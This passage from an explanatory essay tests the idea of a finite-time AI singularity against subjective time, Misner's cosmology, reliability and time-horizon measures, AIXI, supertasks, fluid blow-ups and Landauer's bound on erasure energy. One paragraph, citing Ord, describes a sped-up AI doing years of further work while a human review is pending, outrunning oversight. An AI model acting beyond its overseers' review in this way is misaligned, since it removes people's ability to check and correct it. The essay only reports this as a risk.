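Research also depends on chip factories, physical experiments and human colleagues, which don't speed up when a mind does, so the insider has to wait for them. The next table changes the doubling series slightly to include this wait. Each doubling takes 23 months of thought, which the insider can speed up, and one month of experiments, which nobody can.

| Doubling | Speed during it | Calendar time it takes | Subjective time it takes |
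|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24 months | 2 years |
| 5 | 16 | 2.4 months | 3.3 years |
| 10 | 512 | 1.04 months | 45 years |
| 20 | 524,288 | 1 month | about 44,000 years |
| 30 | about 540 million | 1 month | about 45 million years |

There is no longer a blow-up date, because each doubling takes at least a month. Outsiders see growth accelerate and then settle into a fast exponential. Ord considers a sequence like this plausible, with growth moving from a "human-speed exponential" to a "machine-speed exponential" as rounds approach their minimum length. But insiders eventually experience each doubling as taking twice as long as the one before, so they see linear growth and spend nearly all of their time waiting.

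A mind need not experience the wait for an experiment. An operator could pause it while the experiment ran, or it could slow itself down or work on something else. If it paused for every experiment, each doubling would again take it 23 subjective months. Its subjective time would then depend on when it chose to run, so it would no longer measure how far away outside events were.

How much of a real self-improvement loop runs at a speed set by the outside world is an empirical question. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, an essay on whether Moore's law already feeds back into itself, proposes two thought experiments about the chip maker Intel. In one, Intel's engineers may use only computers of the kind available in 1998. In the other, they receive computers from 2018 in sealed boxes that reveal none of 2018's knowledge. The resulting changes in the pace of chip progress would show how strongly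 that progress depends on the speed of the engineers' computers. Its author, who did not work at Intel, could not say what those changes would be. In both experiments the engineers still think at human speed, so a further test would have to speed up their thinking too while leaving the factories' speed unchanged.

Human supervision also happens in outside time. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation within companies and society's ability to respond. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would wait 19 subjective years for the result of a one-week human review. The reviewers would still have only one week, during which the mind could do 19 years of further work if nobody stopped it.

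### Misner's count of events since the Big Bang

Cosmologists have also asked whether a stretch of past time is finite or infinite. In 1969 the physicist Charles Misner proposed that the Big Bang is infinitely long ago if one counts events instead of seconds. His example was a model he named the Mixmaster universe.

*Soviet Work Suggests Mixmaster Singularity at Origin*, a March 1970 news report in Physics Today, describes how space in the model contracts towards a singularity. As its volume shrinks, space is squeezed alternately into the shape of a pancake and a cigar, faster and faster. There are infinitely many squeezes, yet a clock that could survive them would measure a finite time. The physicist Isaac Khalatnikov, who had studied the same model independently, told Physics Today that the logarithm of time was the more natural measure, and that on this scale "the singularity is at minus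 infinity".

*The Mixmaster Cosmological Metrics* (Misner, 1994) describes another logarithmic clock. It uses a quantity Ω, defined so that the volume of space is proportional to e^(−3Ω). Each time Ω rises by 1, the volume falls to about a twentieth of its previous value. At the singularity, the volume is zero and Ω is infinite. The insider's clock in the doubling series is also logarithmic, advancing by the same amount each time the remaining calendar time halves.

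Infinitely many events are a stronger basis for such a claim than infinitely many instants. *A Finite Universe with no Absolute Beginning* (2025) quotes the philosophers John Earman and Quentin Smith on the standard Big Bang models, in which every instant has an earlier one. The last second before midnight, excluding midnight itself, also contains infinitely many instants and has no final one, yet it lasts one second. Misner's argument requires physically distinct events, and the argument about AI likewise requires distinct steps of thought or distinct improvements.

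Whether the squeezes go on for ever depends on the equations. In a first approximation, a few special solutions appeared to have only finitely many stages before the singularity. Misner reports finding no plausible case of this in better approximations. Khalatnikov and Evgeny Lifshitz found similar behaviour in much more general models, where conditions vary from place to place.

Misner's case is closer to the speeding mind than a black hole is, because it compares a clock with a count of events rather than two clocks that disagree. Counting squeezes doesn't remove the singularity, which an ordinary clock would still reach after a finite time. Likewise, counting thoughts doesn't change the calendar date of the blow-up.

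Both counts also assume that time can be divided endlessly. *On the physical basis of cosmic time* (2008) examines how far back towards the Big Bang the concept of time remains physically well defined, and questions whether it does even as far back as the Planck scale. The Planck time is about 5.4 × 10^−44 seconds, and physicists expect their present theories to fail around that scale. Logarithmic clocks reach it soon. Between one second after the singularity and one Planck time after it, Misner's Ω changes by only about 33. In the smooth doubling series, the insider has lived about 473 subjective years when one Planck time is left, so the rest of the infinite wait would have to fit into that last interval.

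If speed levelled off earlier, the insider would reach the calendar date, but the process would not reach infinity by either clock. With a limit of a billion times human speed, the insider would reach that limit after 83 subjective years, when 0.13 calendar seconds remained in year 4. At that speed, 0.13 seconds is four more subjective years, so the insider would have lived about 87 subjective years by the end of year 4.

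## If a measure of ability did reach infinity, what would have happened?

A measure of ability could reach infinity without anything happening that physics forbids, because some measures become infinite when a machine stops making mistakes at a limited set of tasks. What an infinite value would mean depends on the quantity being measured, and Thorstad points out that any singularity hypothesis has to begin by specifying one.

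### Infinities that come from the measure

Engineers often rate a machine by its mean time between failures. Ord uses this measure to show how an infinite reading can be harmless. Suppose a machine gets 90 per cent of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
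| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The last column follows the formula 100/(10 − t), with t in months. This is a hyperbola with r = 2 that reaches infinity at month 10, even though the percentage of tasks done correctly rises in a straight line. Three days before month 10, the machine fails once in a thousand tasks, and at month 10 it no longer fails.

Ord borrows a distinction from physics to describe such cases. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon and another at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the first is a coordinate singularity, which disappears in other coordinates. The infinity at the centre is an essential singularity, which no change of coordinates removes. The machine's infinity at month 10 is of the first kind, because it disappears when one counts correct answers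 instead of measuring the gaps between failures.

Hutter gives a similar example in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. Perfect chess exists, since a player could in principle search every line of play to the end of the game. Suppose a perfect player has intelligence I = 1 and a program's intelligence at time t is t, so the program reaches 1 at t = 1. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the same program scores 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a player at 1 seems a thousand times better than a player at 0.001, but not infinitely better.

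The stretched scale can still be more useful when a task has many steps. A program that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about one chance in 23,000 of completing 1,000 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent its chance is 37 per cent, and at 99.99 per cent it is 90 per cent. Hutter allows that a tiny advantage might similarly decide which agents survive in a society of near-perfect ones.

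### Which changes of scale remove the date

Suppose A goes to infinity at t*, and B is another measure that always rises when A does. B also goes to infinity at t* unless it has a ceiling as A rises, in which case it approaches a finite value. The next table applies four scales to the hyperbola 4/(4 − t) from the earlier sections.

| Scale | At the start | When A = 1,000 | When A = 1 billion | As t approaches year 4 |
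|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 | infinity |
| √A | 1 | 32 | 31,623 | infinity |
| ln A | 0 | 6.9 | 20.7 | infinity |
| 1 − 1/A | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999999999 | 1 |

On the fourth scale, the hyperbola becomes the straight line t/4. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either one grows without bound, the other does too. The first three scales are therefore similar to one another, but the fourth is not similar to them.

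Changing to a similar measure can change the returns exponent, but not whether there is a blow-up date. If r = 2 for A, the exponent is 3 for √A and 1.5 for A². Whether growth is super-exponential depends more on the measure, because the logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential. Researchers can therefore agree about the blow-up date but disagree about whether growth is super-exponential, if some use a measure and others use its logarithm.

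Changing the scale can make a measure reach infinity at a finite date only if the new scale assigns infinity to a level the system reaches by then, as 1/(1 − I) does for perfect chess, where I = 1. Ordinary exponential growth stays finite at every date on any scale that gives each finite level a finite number.

A measure may also have a ceiling because it covers more kinds of ability. Ord suggests that the efficiency of AI software could go to infinity while overall ability levelled off below the human level in some fields. The date would then mark only when the problems that more computing can solve were effectively solved. The most likely exceptions are tasks whose results no program can check, since much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes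 such a gap. In METR's November tests, models kept improving exponentially on some measures, but METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations that the models were asked to design useful.

### An infinite time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time, could become infinite in a similar way. If an AI succeeded at least half the time on every task that human experts can do, its horizon would be infinite, because its success rate would not fall below 50 per cent at any task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, makes this argument and adds that such an AI need not be arbitrarily capable. Another AI could still be faster, cheaper or able to do things that no human can. Matching experts at everything would be an enormous change, but nothing physical would have become infinite.

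Sources disagree about whether the horizon would ever become infinite. A comment on *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's announcement of the paper, argues that it must jump at some point, because an AI that could almost always do work that takes a professional ten years would hardly need four more doublings to do work that takes 160 years. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* objects that this assumes AI fails at long tasks because they are difficult, when long tasks also have more steps. If every step carries some chance of an unrecoverable error, the chance of success must fall towards zero as tasks get longer, and the horizon stays finite.

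The objection holds if the failure rate is constant. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* compares that case with radioactive decay, treating the 50 per cent horizon as the agent's half-life. This half-life is about 0.69 times the mean time to failure, so it is infinite only if the agent never fails. But Ord later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the failure rate probably falls during a task. If it falls quickly enough, an AI could have an infinite horizon despite some risk of failure at every step.

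If the failure rate in the nth hour of a task is 0.3/n² per hour, the total risk over infinitely many hours is about 0.49, which leaves at least a 61 per cent chance of finishing a task of any length. If the rate is 0.3/n instead, the total grows without limit, and the chance of success drops below half during the sixth hour. The Zeno condition also depends on whether a sum is finite, but it adds up generation times instead of risks. Ord found that the failure rate declines, but this does not establish that it declines fast enough to keep the total finite over tasks much longer than those tested.

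No test could confirm an infinite horizon, since every test has a longest task. In May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use, and the November update added longer ones. Horizons at high success rates are even harder to measure. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a horizon at 99 per cent success would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. If 2 per cent of the tasks were faulty, even an AI that never made a mistake could have a measured 99 per cent horizon of zero.

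The scale is also uneven over the range that METR can measure. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. An apparent acceleration could come partly from easy stretches of the scale.

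Forecasts can still depend heavily on whether the horizon goes to infinity. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 8 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. The AI Futures model, a well-known AI timelines forecast, uses such a setting. According to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, changing it from 8 per cent to zero moves the model's date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. METR says there is little data on the right value.

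An infinite horizon also wouldn't by itself make the improvement loop infinitely fast. As Ord notes, the horizon measures the duration of tasks, not the speed of the AI. An AI that never failed might still need three months to train its successor.

### The best possible agent

If intelligence has a maximum, "infinite intelligence" may not mean anything. In 2007 Hutter and the computer scientist Shane Legg proposed a formal measure of this kind, based on how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments:

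Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could produce. V is the agent's expected reward in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score cannot exceed 1 either.

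The agent with the highest score is AIXI, which *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) presents as a mathematical model of a superintelligent agent. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run it, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including some that run for ever without producing anything, and no general method can identify all of those.

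Hutter writes that AIXI could make optimal decisions if it had infinite computing power. So even if a computer became infinitely fast, the most intelligent agent it could run would have a finite score. That agent still could not predict a fair coin toss or win a game from a hopeless position.

Hutter says that, at face value, a maximum would make an intelligence explosion impossible. But the ceiling of 1 depends partly on the scale. On the scale 1/(Υmax − Υ), where Υmax is AIXI's score, computable agents can score arbitrarily high by getting closer to AIXI, though AIXI stays at the top whatever the scale. In practice, it matters more how far humans are below AIXI. Hutter doubts that people are close to the maximum but cannot rule it out, and if they are far below it, they might well experience the rise towards it as an explosion.

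The scores also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that, for any computable agent, some choice of language puts its score very close to the maximum. The measure therefore supports the idea of a best possible agent better than any estimate of how far away that agent is.

On another formal measure, even one step of improvement may be impossible. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) ranks idealised machines by which infinite ordinals, a kind of infinite counting number, they can recognise. A machine ranks above another if it knows the other's code and knows that everything the other believes about mathematics is true. So a machine that knows both things about the machines it designs cannot, working alone, design one more intelligent than itself. The result may not apply to today's AI systems,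 because developers train them with no guarantee that what they believe about mathematics is true. It also doesn't rule out several machines together designing one more intelligent than themselves.

### The state of the system at the date

But suppose the measure is sound and a machine completes every doubling in the series before year 4. What state is the machine in at year 4?

Philosophers call an infinite series of actions completed in a finite time a supertask. The best-known example is a lamp the philosopher James Thomson described in 1954. If someone pressed its switch at the end of each doubling, the lamp would go on at year 2, off at year 3, on at year 3.5 and so on. Thomson argued that it cannot be on at year 4, because every time it went on, it later went off. By the same reasoning, it cannot be off. Since a lamp must be one or the other, he concluded that the series of presses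 is impossible.

Paul Benacerraf showed in 1962 that this conclusion does not follow. Thomson's instructions cover only moments before year 4. During that time, every "on" is followed by an "off" and every "off" by an "on", but the lamp could be either on or off at year 4 without contradicting the instructions. Thomson later accepted that the argument had failed.

The lamp's final state depends on something besides the sequence of presses. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton described a version in which a bouncing ball closes the lamp's circuit whenever it touches a metal plate. Each bounce takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so the ball bounces infinitely often in a finite time and then lies still on the plate, leaving the lamp on. If contact with the plate breaks the circuit instead, the lamp ends up off.

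The same applies to the doubling series. If each doubling produces a new version of the machine, the series does not determine whether the version running at year 4 has an odd or an even number, or whether any machine is running at all. For some quantities, we can fill this gap by assuming that they change without jumps. For example, the machine whose reliability rose by one point a month would be at 100 per cent at month 10. That assumption does not give a speed at year 4, because the speeds before then do not approach any finite value.

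The formulas give numbers for dates after the blow-up, but those numbers don't describe the process. For the power laws that start at 1 and initially grow at 25 per cent a year, the formula at twice the blow-up date gives 1 if r = 1.5, −1 if r = 2 and an imaginary number if r = 3. With r = 1.5, capability would be falling after the blow-up, although the original equation requires it to rise. With r = 2, the negative values satisfy the equation, but they belong to a separate solution that is not connected to the first. In the reliability example, the formula gives 101 per cent at month 11.

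Mathematicians can sometimes continue a solution past a blow-up by adding a rule. In Newton's theory of gravity, two point masses that fall straight towards each other reach infinite speed when they meet. It is sensible to treat the collision as a bounce, because in a very near miss the masses swing around each other and fly back almost the way they came. Models of self-improvement have no comparable near misses to derive a rule from.

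### Infinite speeds in physics

The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water, also have solutions that blow up. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time if a smooth outside force acts on it. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for a million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved that blow-up can happen without an outside force.

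An earlier proof by Alpöge and Buckmaster shows how a flow can reach that point. It covers several related equations, including those for a fluid without viscosity. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that their method starts with a flow and repeatedly adds small, local, rapidly varying corrections. The larger motion amplifies each correction exponentially until that correction dominates the flow, in time for the next, finer one. As in the doubling series, infinitely many stages fit into a finite time.

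Only some quantities would become infinite. If a flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations reached infinite speed, its total energy would stay finite because the fastest region shrinks as its speed rises. Tao proved in 2013 that no particle in such a fluid can travel infinitely far in a finite time. The equations do not determine what happens next. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026) explains that, under a weaker definition of a solution, the flow can continue past that point, possibly in more than one way.

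Caltech's *Pushing the Boundaries of Fluid Equations* compares a blow-up to a driving simulation in which a car goes from 50 to 60 miles an hour and then to infinity. Anyone watching would conclude that something was wrong with the simulation. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale, but real water consists of molecules about 0.3 nanometres apart, so a smooth speed at every point doesn't describe anything in a region only a few molecules wide. The version in these proofs also assumes that the fluid cannot be compressed, which becomes inaccurate as the flow approaches the speed of sound, about 1,500 metres a second in water.

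In 1992 the mathematician Zhihong Xia proved that, under Newton's laws, five point masses can fly infinitely far apart in a finite time without any of them colliding. Four of the masses form two pairs, which orbit in parallel planes far apart. The fifth, which is lighter, shuttles between them. Each time it arrives, the pair's gravity throws it back faster, and the pair recoils outwards. Each trip covers more distance in less time, and infinitely many trips fit into a finite period.

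The energy comes from the pairs, whose members move ever closer together. Point masses can release unlimited energy this way because they have no size, but two stars like the Sun would touch when their centres were 1.4 million kilometres apart, circling each other at a relative speed of about 440 kilometres a second. Newton's laws also set no speed limit, whereas nothing real can travel faster than light.

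Both infinities depend on assumptions that are usually harmless, namely that a fluid is continuous and that a star is a point. The hyperbolic models of self-improvement also depend on an assumption, that improvement can keep getting faster without limit. Unless only the measure becomes infinite, as with reliability, a blow-up shows that such an assumption must fail before the predicted date, but not how long before. The fluid equations work well until the flow varies over distances of a few nanometres, whereas von Foerster's population formula failed decades before its doomsday.

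## How much irreversible computation would it take, and what does Landauer's bound allow?

If a machine's irreversible operations per second grew like the hyperbola in the doubling series, it would perform infinitely many before the blow-up date. Landauer's bound, the least heat that erasing one bit can release, implies that these operations would require infinite energy at a fixed temperature. It also implies that the machine's total energy use would rise so slowly that it would run short of power, or of ways to get rid of heat, long before the total was large.

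### The entropy of one bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed the bound in 1961. Its derivation starts with a memory that stores one bit as the position of a particle, on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. If the two positions are equally likely, the memory's entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Resetting the memory to 0 leaves only one possible position, so the entropy falls to k ln 1 = 0.

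The memory has therefore lost k ln 2 of entropy. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, and therefore

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, Landauer's bound is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10^−21 joules per bit erased, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

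The bound applies only to operations that merge different states into one. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so the input can't be recovered from an output of 0. A NOT gate merges no states, since a second NOT restores the original bit, so the bound sets no minimum heat for it.

Cooling the machine doesn't reduce the minimum energy per erased bit if its surroundings stay warm. Erasing a bit at 3 kelvin can release a hundred times less heat than at 300 kelvin, but a refrigerator then has to pump that heat into a room at 300 kelvin. Even with a perfect refrigerator, the total is still at least 2.87 × 10^−21 joules per bit. Releasing the heat into deep space, at 2.7 kelvin, would lower the bound about 110-fold.

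### Experimental tests

Nobody tested the bound directly for about fifty years, partly because such small amounts of heat are hard to measure. Physicists then learned to calculate the heat from a particle's path and the forces acting on it. The first test using this method appeared in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full.

Their one-bit memory was a silica bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, held in water. A laser beam jumped between two nearby points 10,000 times a second, which created two wells where the bead could rest. To erase the bit, the researchers dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the wells, moved the water so that it dragged the bead towards the left well, and raised the barrier again. They used the same procedure whichever well the bead started in.

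Slower erasure released less heat. According to the fitted curve, a 10-second push released about 1.5 kT on average, roughly twice the bound. As pushes grew longer, the average approached 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.69 kT. The bound applies only to the average, and some individual runs released less heat because random kicks from water molecules pushed the bead the right way.

The bead ended in the correct well at most about 95 per cent of the time, and the 0.72 kT is an average over successful runs only. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided this problem. They tracked a smaller particle with a camera and steered it with electric fields, which allowed a barrier high enough for complete erasure. The work required approached 0.71 kT, with an uncertainty of 0.03. In a control experiment, they raised and lowered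 the barrier in the same way but let the particle end up on either side, so no information was erased, and the work approached 0.05 kT. The control is the best evidence that the work required for erasure comes from merging states, not from moving the particle.

Other groups have approached the bound with electrical circuits, nanomagnets and quantum systems. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reports that erasing a bit can take less work than kT ln 2 if the memory has wells of unequal size. This apparent exception is consistent with the second law because moving the particle into the larger well reduces the memory's entropy by less than k ln 2.

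A fast computer cannot wait ten seconds for each erasure. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) studied how much more energy faster erasure takes, using a tiny lever that vibrates about 1,090 times a second. When erasure took about a fifth of a second, the energy used was within 1 per cent of the bound. The extra energy grew in inverse proportion to the duration of the erasure. Below about two milliseconds, the heat had no time to leave the lever, which raised the minimum from 0.69 kT to 1 kT, before counting the extra energy needed for speed. Even an idealised procedure would need about 3.2 kT to erase a bit in half a millisecond.

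### The dispute over the proof

The derivation above applies the second law to a single particle, whose random motion is as large as the effect in question. Philosophers of physics have argued for decades over whether this is legitimate.

In 2007 James Ladyman and colleagues offered a proof by contradiction of Landauer's bound. They argued that a device that erased bits while releasing less heat than the bound requires could form part of an engine that did nothing except turn heat into work, which the second law forbids. John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, rejected the proof in *Waiting for Landauer* (2011). He argued that the processes the proof allowed already broke the second law without such a device. They also seemed to permit erasure without releasing heat, since a molecule storing a bit could be left alone if it was on the left and shifted there if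 it was on the right.

Ladyman and Robertson (2013), in *Landauer Defended*, replied that this procedure changes the molecule's position while also using that position to decide what happens. A real device would need a separate record of where the molecule had been. With that record, moving the molecule is reversible and requires no minimum release of heat, but the record still contains a bit that must be erased.

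Norton's more serious objection is that thermal fluctuations, the random motion of molecules, can reverse any molecular-scale step. Completing a step reliably therefore requires an increase in entropy. For completion to be W times as likely as a return to the starting point, entropy must increase by at least k ln W. Odds of 20 to 1 require about 3k, more than four times Landauer's k ln 2. Reducing the chance of reversal to one in 10^20 would require 46k. *Too Good to be True* (Norton, 2025) argues that every step requires this entropy increase, whether or not it erases anything.

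Wayne Myrvold's *Shakin' All Over* (2020) derives the bound from statistical mechanics without ignoring fluctuations or assuming that any process is perfectly reversible. In a joint note, *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"* (2023), Myrvold and Norton agree that their results are compatible. Myrvold counts the entropy produced in the memory and the heat reservoirs around it, while Norton also includes the apparatus that moves the barriers and applies the forces.

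The experiments do not settle this disagreement because they also leave out the apparatus. Jun and colleagues deliberately excluded the energy used by the camera, the computer and the lighting, so their near-zero control result is not evidence against Norton's claim about the whole system.

Norton also objects to extending the formula to bits with unequal odds. A bit that is 0 with 90 per cent probability has an information entropy of 0.33k, which suggests that erasing it could add less than half as much entropy to the surroundings as erasing a bit with even odds. Norton points out that the erasure procedures in the literature add k ln 2 whatever the odds, because they first let the memory move freely between its two states.

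The dispute over erasing ordinary bits matters little for infinite self-improvement. If Norton is right, each operation dissipates several times more energy than the bound requires, and an infinite number of operations still needs infinite energy. The objection matters more for reversible computing, which relies on steps that dissipate almost no energy.

### Counting operations up to the date

Like subjective time, the total number of irreversible operations can be finite or infinite, depending on how steeply the rate rises. Write τ again for the time left before the blow-up date, and τ0 for its value at the start. Suppose that a machine starts at R0 irreversible operations per second and that the rate then grows as

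R = R0(τ0/τ)^p

Adding up the operations since the start gives a different result for each range of p.

| p | Operations performed when τ is left | Total before the date |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | rises towards a ceiling | R0τ0/(1 − p) |
| 1 | R0τ0 ln(τ0/τ) | infinite |
| above 1 | R0τ0[(τ0/τ)^(p−1) − 1]/(p − 1) | infinite |

The rate goes to infinity in all three cases. The hyperbola in the doubling series has p = 1, the smallest value for which the total is infinite. With p = 0.5, the total is only twice what the machine would have done had it kept its starting rate.

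This total covers the whole machine, unlike one mind's subjective time, so it makes no difference whether the gains go into faster minds or more of them.

The formula can give a finite total only because it treats operations as a continuous flow. Real operations come in whole numbers. If there are finitely many, there is a shortest gap between consecutive operations, so the rate has a maximum. A machine that passed every finite rate of irreversible operations would therefore have to perform infinitely many, whatever the value of p.

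Capability could also rise without a matching rise in operations, since better software may need fewer operations to do the same research. But Ord proved that a loop that improves in rounds needs infinitely many rounds to reach infinity. If every round erases even one bit, for example by overwriting part of the previous version, the total number of erased bits is again infinite. Avoiding all erasure would require keeping every old version and writing each new one into blank memory, which would take unlimited memory.

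### A gigawatt machine at the bound

Suppose a machine works exactly at Landauer's bound at 300 kelvin. Four years before the blow-up date, it uses 1 gigawatt, about as much as a large power station produces, and erases 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second. From then on, its rate of operation follows the hyperbola with p = 1, and its power use rises in proportion.

| Time left | Power (watts) | Comparable to | Energy used so far (joules) |
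|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 10^9 | a large power station | 0 |
| a day and a half | 10^12 | over a quarter of the world's electricity | 8.7 × 10^17 |
| 1.8 hours | 1.9 × 10^13 | all human energy use | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| 0.7 seconds | 1.7 × 10^17 | all the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 2.4 × 10^18 |
| 3.3 × 10^−10 seconds | 3.8 × 10^26 | the Sun's entire output | 5.1 × 10^18 |

By the time the machine's power matches the Sun's output, it has used 5.1 × 10^18 joules. The world uses about 6 × 10^20 joules a year, so this is about three days of the world's energy use.

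The total stays small until extremely close to the date because the high power lasts so briefly. Each halving of the remaining time doubles the power but takes half as long as the one before, so each adds the same 8.7 × 10^16 joules, or about 77 minutes of world energy use. Infinitely many halvings would use infinite energy, but one Planck time before the date, the machine would have used only about nine days' worth of the world's energy.

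Power would therefore stop this machine long before total energy did. With 1.8 hours left, it would need the combined output of every power station, engine and boiler on Earth, and 55 minutes later it would need twice that.

Getting rid of the heat would be just as hard. A surface at 300 kelvin facing cold space radiates about 460 watts per square metre. To radiate 1.9 × 10^13 watts, the machine would need about 41,000 square kilometres of surface, roughly the area of Switzerland, and that area would have to double within the next 55 minutes. Running hotter would help somewhat. At 600 kelvin, the minimum heat released per erased bit doubles, but each square metre radiates 16 times as much, so the same surface could support eight times as many operations.

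The example also assumes that erasing faster takes no extra energy per erasure. If the machine speeds up by running each of its parts faster, the experiments with beads and levers suggest that the energy per erasure eventually rises in proportion to speed. Power would then grow with the square of the speed (p = 2). Starting again from 1 gigawatt, the machine would match all human energy use about 11 days before the date instead of 1.8 hours before. By then it would have used about as much energy as the world uses in 10 days, so power would still run out first.

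None of this rules out enormous growth. When the machine matches human energy use, it is 19,000 times faster than at the start. *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, a forum post, argues that growth would probably break down before a singularity because of Landauer's bound and diminishing returns to computing power. A commenter replied that growth in a finite universe obviously never becomes infinite, but that ten doublings beyond human intelligence in a week would count as a singularity. The bound supports the post's argument against a literal infinity, but it doesn't show that growth would stop anywhere near human ability.

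### Computing without erasing

Landauer's bound applies only to operations that merge states, so a computer that never merged any could in principle release less heat. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done this way.

Reversible computers are built from gates whose outputs keep enough information to recover their inputs. One such gate leaves the first two of its three bits unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the first bit AND the second. Applying the gate again restores all three bits.

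A long computation built from these gates leaves behind many intermediate results, and erasing them would release the heat that the gates had saved. In Bennett's solution, the computer runs forwards and keeps every intermediate result, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs backwards to return everything else to its original state, leaving only the input and the answer.

*Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a supporting experiment in which researchers moved electric charge through a resistor. When the transfer did not erase known information, the energy lost could be much less than kT ln 2.

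Running backwards roughly doubles the number of steps, and storing the intermediate results can take a huge amount of memory. Bennett later showed how to save memory by running more steps. If a computation is divided into 1,024 stretches, a computer that saves the result of every stretch needs 1,024 stored results and about 2,000 runs of a stretch. The computer can instead split the computation in half repeatedly and undo each intermediate result as soon as it is no longer needed. It then needs only about 11 stored results at a time, but 3^10 = 59,049 runs.

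### Why speed still costs energy

In an ordinary chip, a sudden voltage change drives charge through the wires and turns energy into heat. If the voltage rises and falls gradually, the circuit loses less energy and can recover some of the rest. Engineers call this adiabatic computing. For slow enough changes, the energy lost per step is roughly proportional to speed, so doubling the speed doubles the loss per step and quadruples the power lost.

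This favours many slow chips over a few fast ones. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the reversible-computing company Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that a chip running at half speed uses a quarter of the power. Two such chips can therefore do the work of one fast chip with half the power, if the work can be divided between them.

With a fixed power supply, the number of chips has to grow much faster than the amount of computing. Let n chips each run at speed f and use power cf², where c is a constant. The total power is P = ncf² and the total number of steps per second is R = nf, so

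R = √(nP/c)

To double the number of steps per second without using more power, an operator needs four times as many chips, each running at half the speed. Even with unlimited chips, each mind would therefore think more slowly as the total number of steps per second grew. This would suit a research community that expanded by adding copies, but the doubling series depends on minds speeding up.

For a single mind whose speed follows the hyperbola, a reversible machine's power would grow as 1/τ² instead of 1/τ. Suppose the reversible machine starts at 1 kilowatt, a million times less than the gigawatt machine, and speeds up in the same way. Its advantage halves each time the speed doubles. Two minutes before the date, when both machines are a million times faster than at the start, they use the same power, and from then on the reversible machine uses more. The comparison is somewhat unfair to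 the reversible machine, because erasing bits faster also takes extra energy, but it shows that running faster takes more power even without erasure.

Errors also force a reversible computer to erase bits. Heat, radiation and faulty parts occasionally flip a bit, and correcting it leaves behind information about where the error occurred. The computer has to erase this information to make room for the next correction. If one step in a million goes wrong at random, recording which ones takes at least 0.00002 bits per step on average. Even if the computer erased nothing else, it could reduce erasure by at most a factor of about 47,000 compared with a machine that erases one bit per step.

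A saving of that size would be very valuable for ordinary computing, because reversible computers could do far more with a given energy supply. But on a hyperbola it gains less than two hours. The gigawatt machine matched human energy use 1.8 hours before the date, and with 47,000 times less energy per step it would do so 0.14 seconds before.

If Norton is right about fluctuations, reversible computing could save much less. Each reliable molecular-scale step would then create several k of entropy, and a reversible computer takes more steps than an ordinary one. Bennett proposed a computer that random thermal motion would drive slowly along a single path until it fell into an energy trap at the end. Norton replies that this works only if the whole computation is treated as one long step, and that the random wandering is itself thermodynamically irreversible.

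### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

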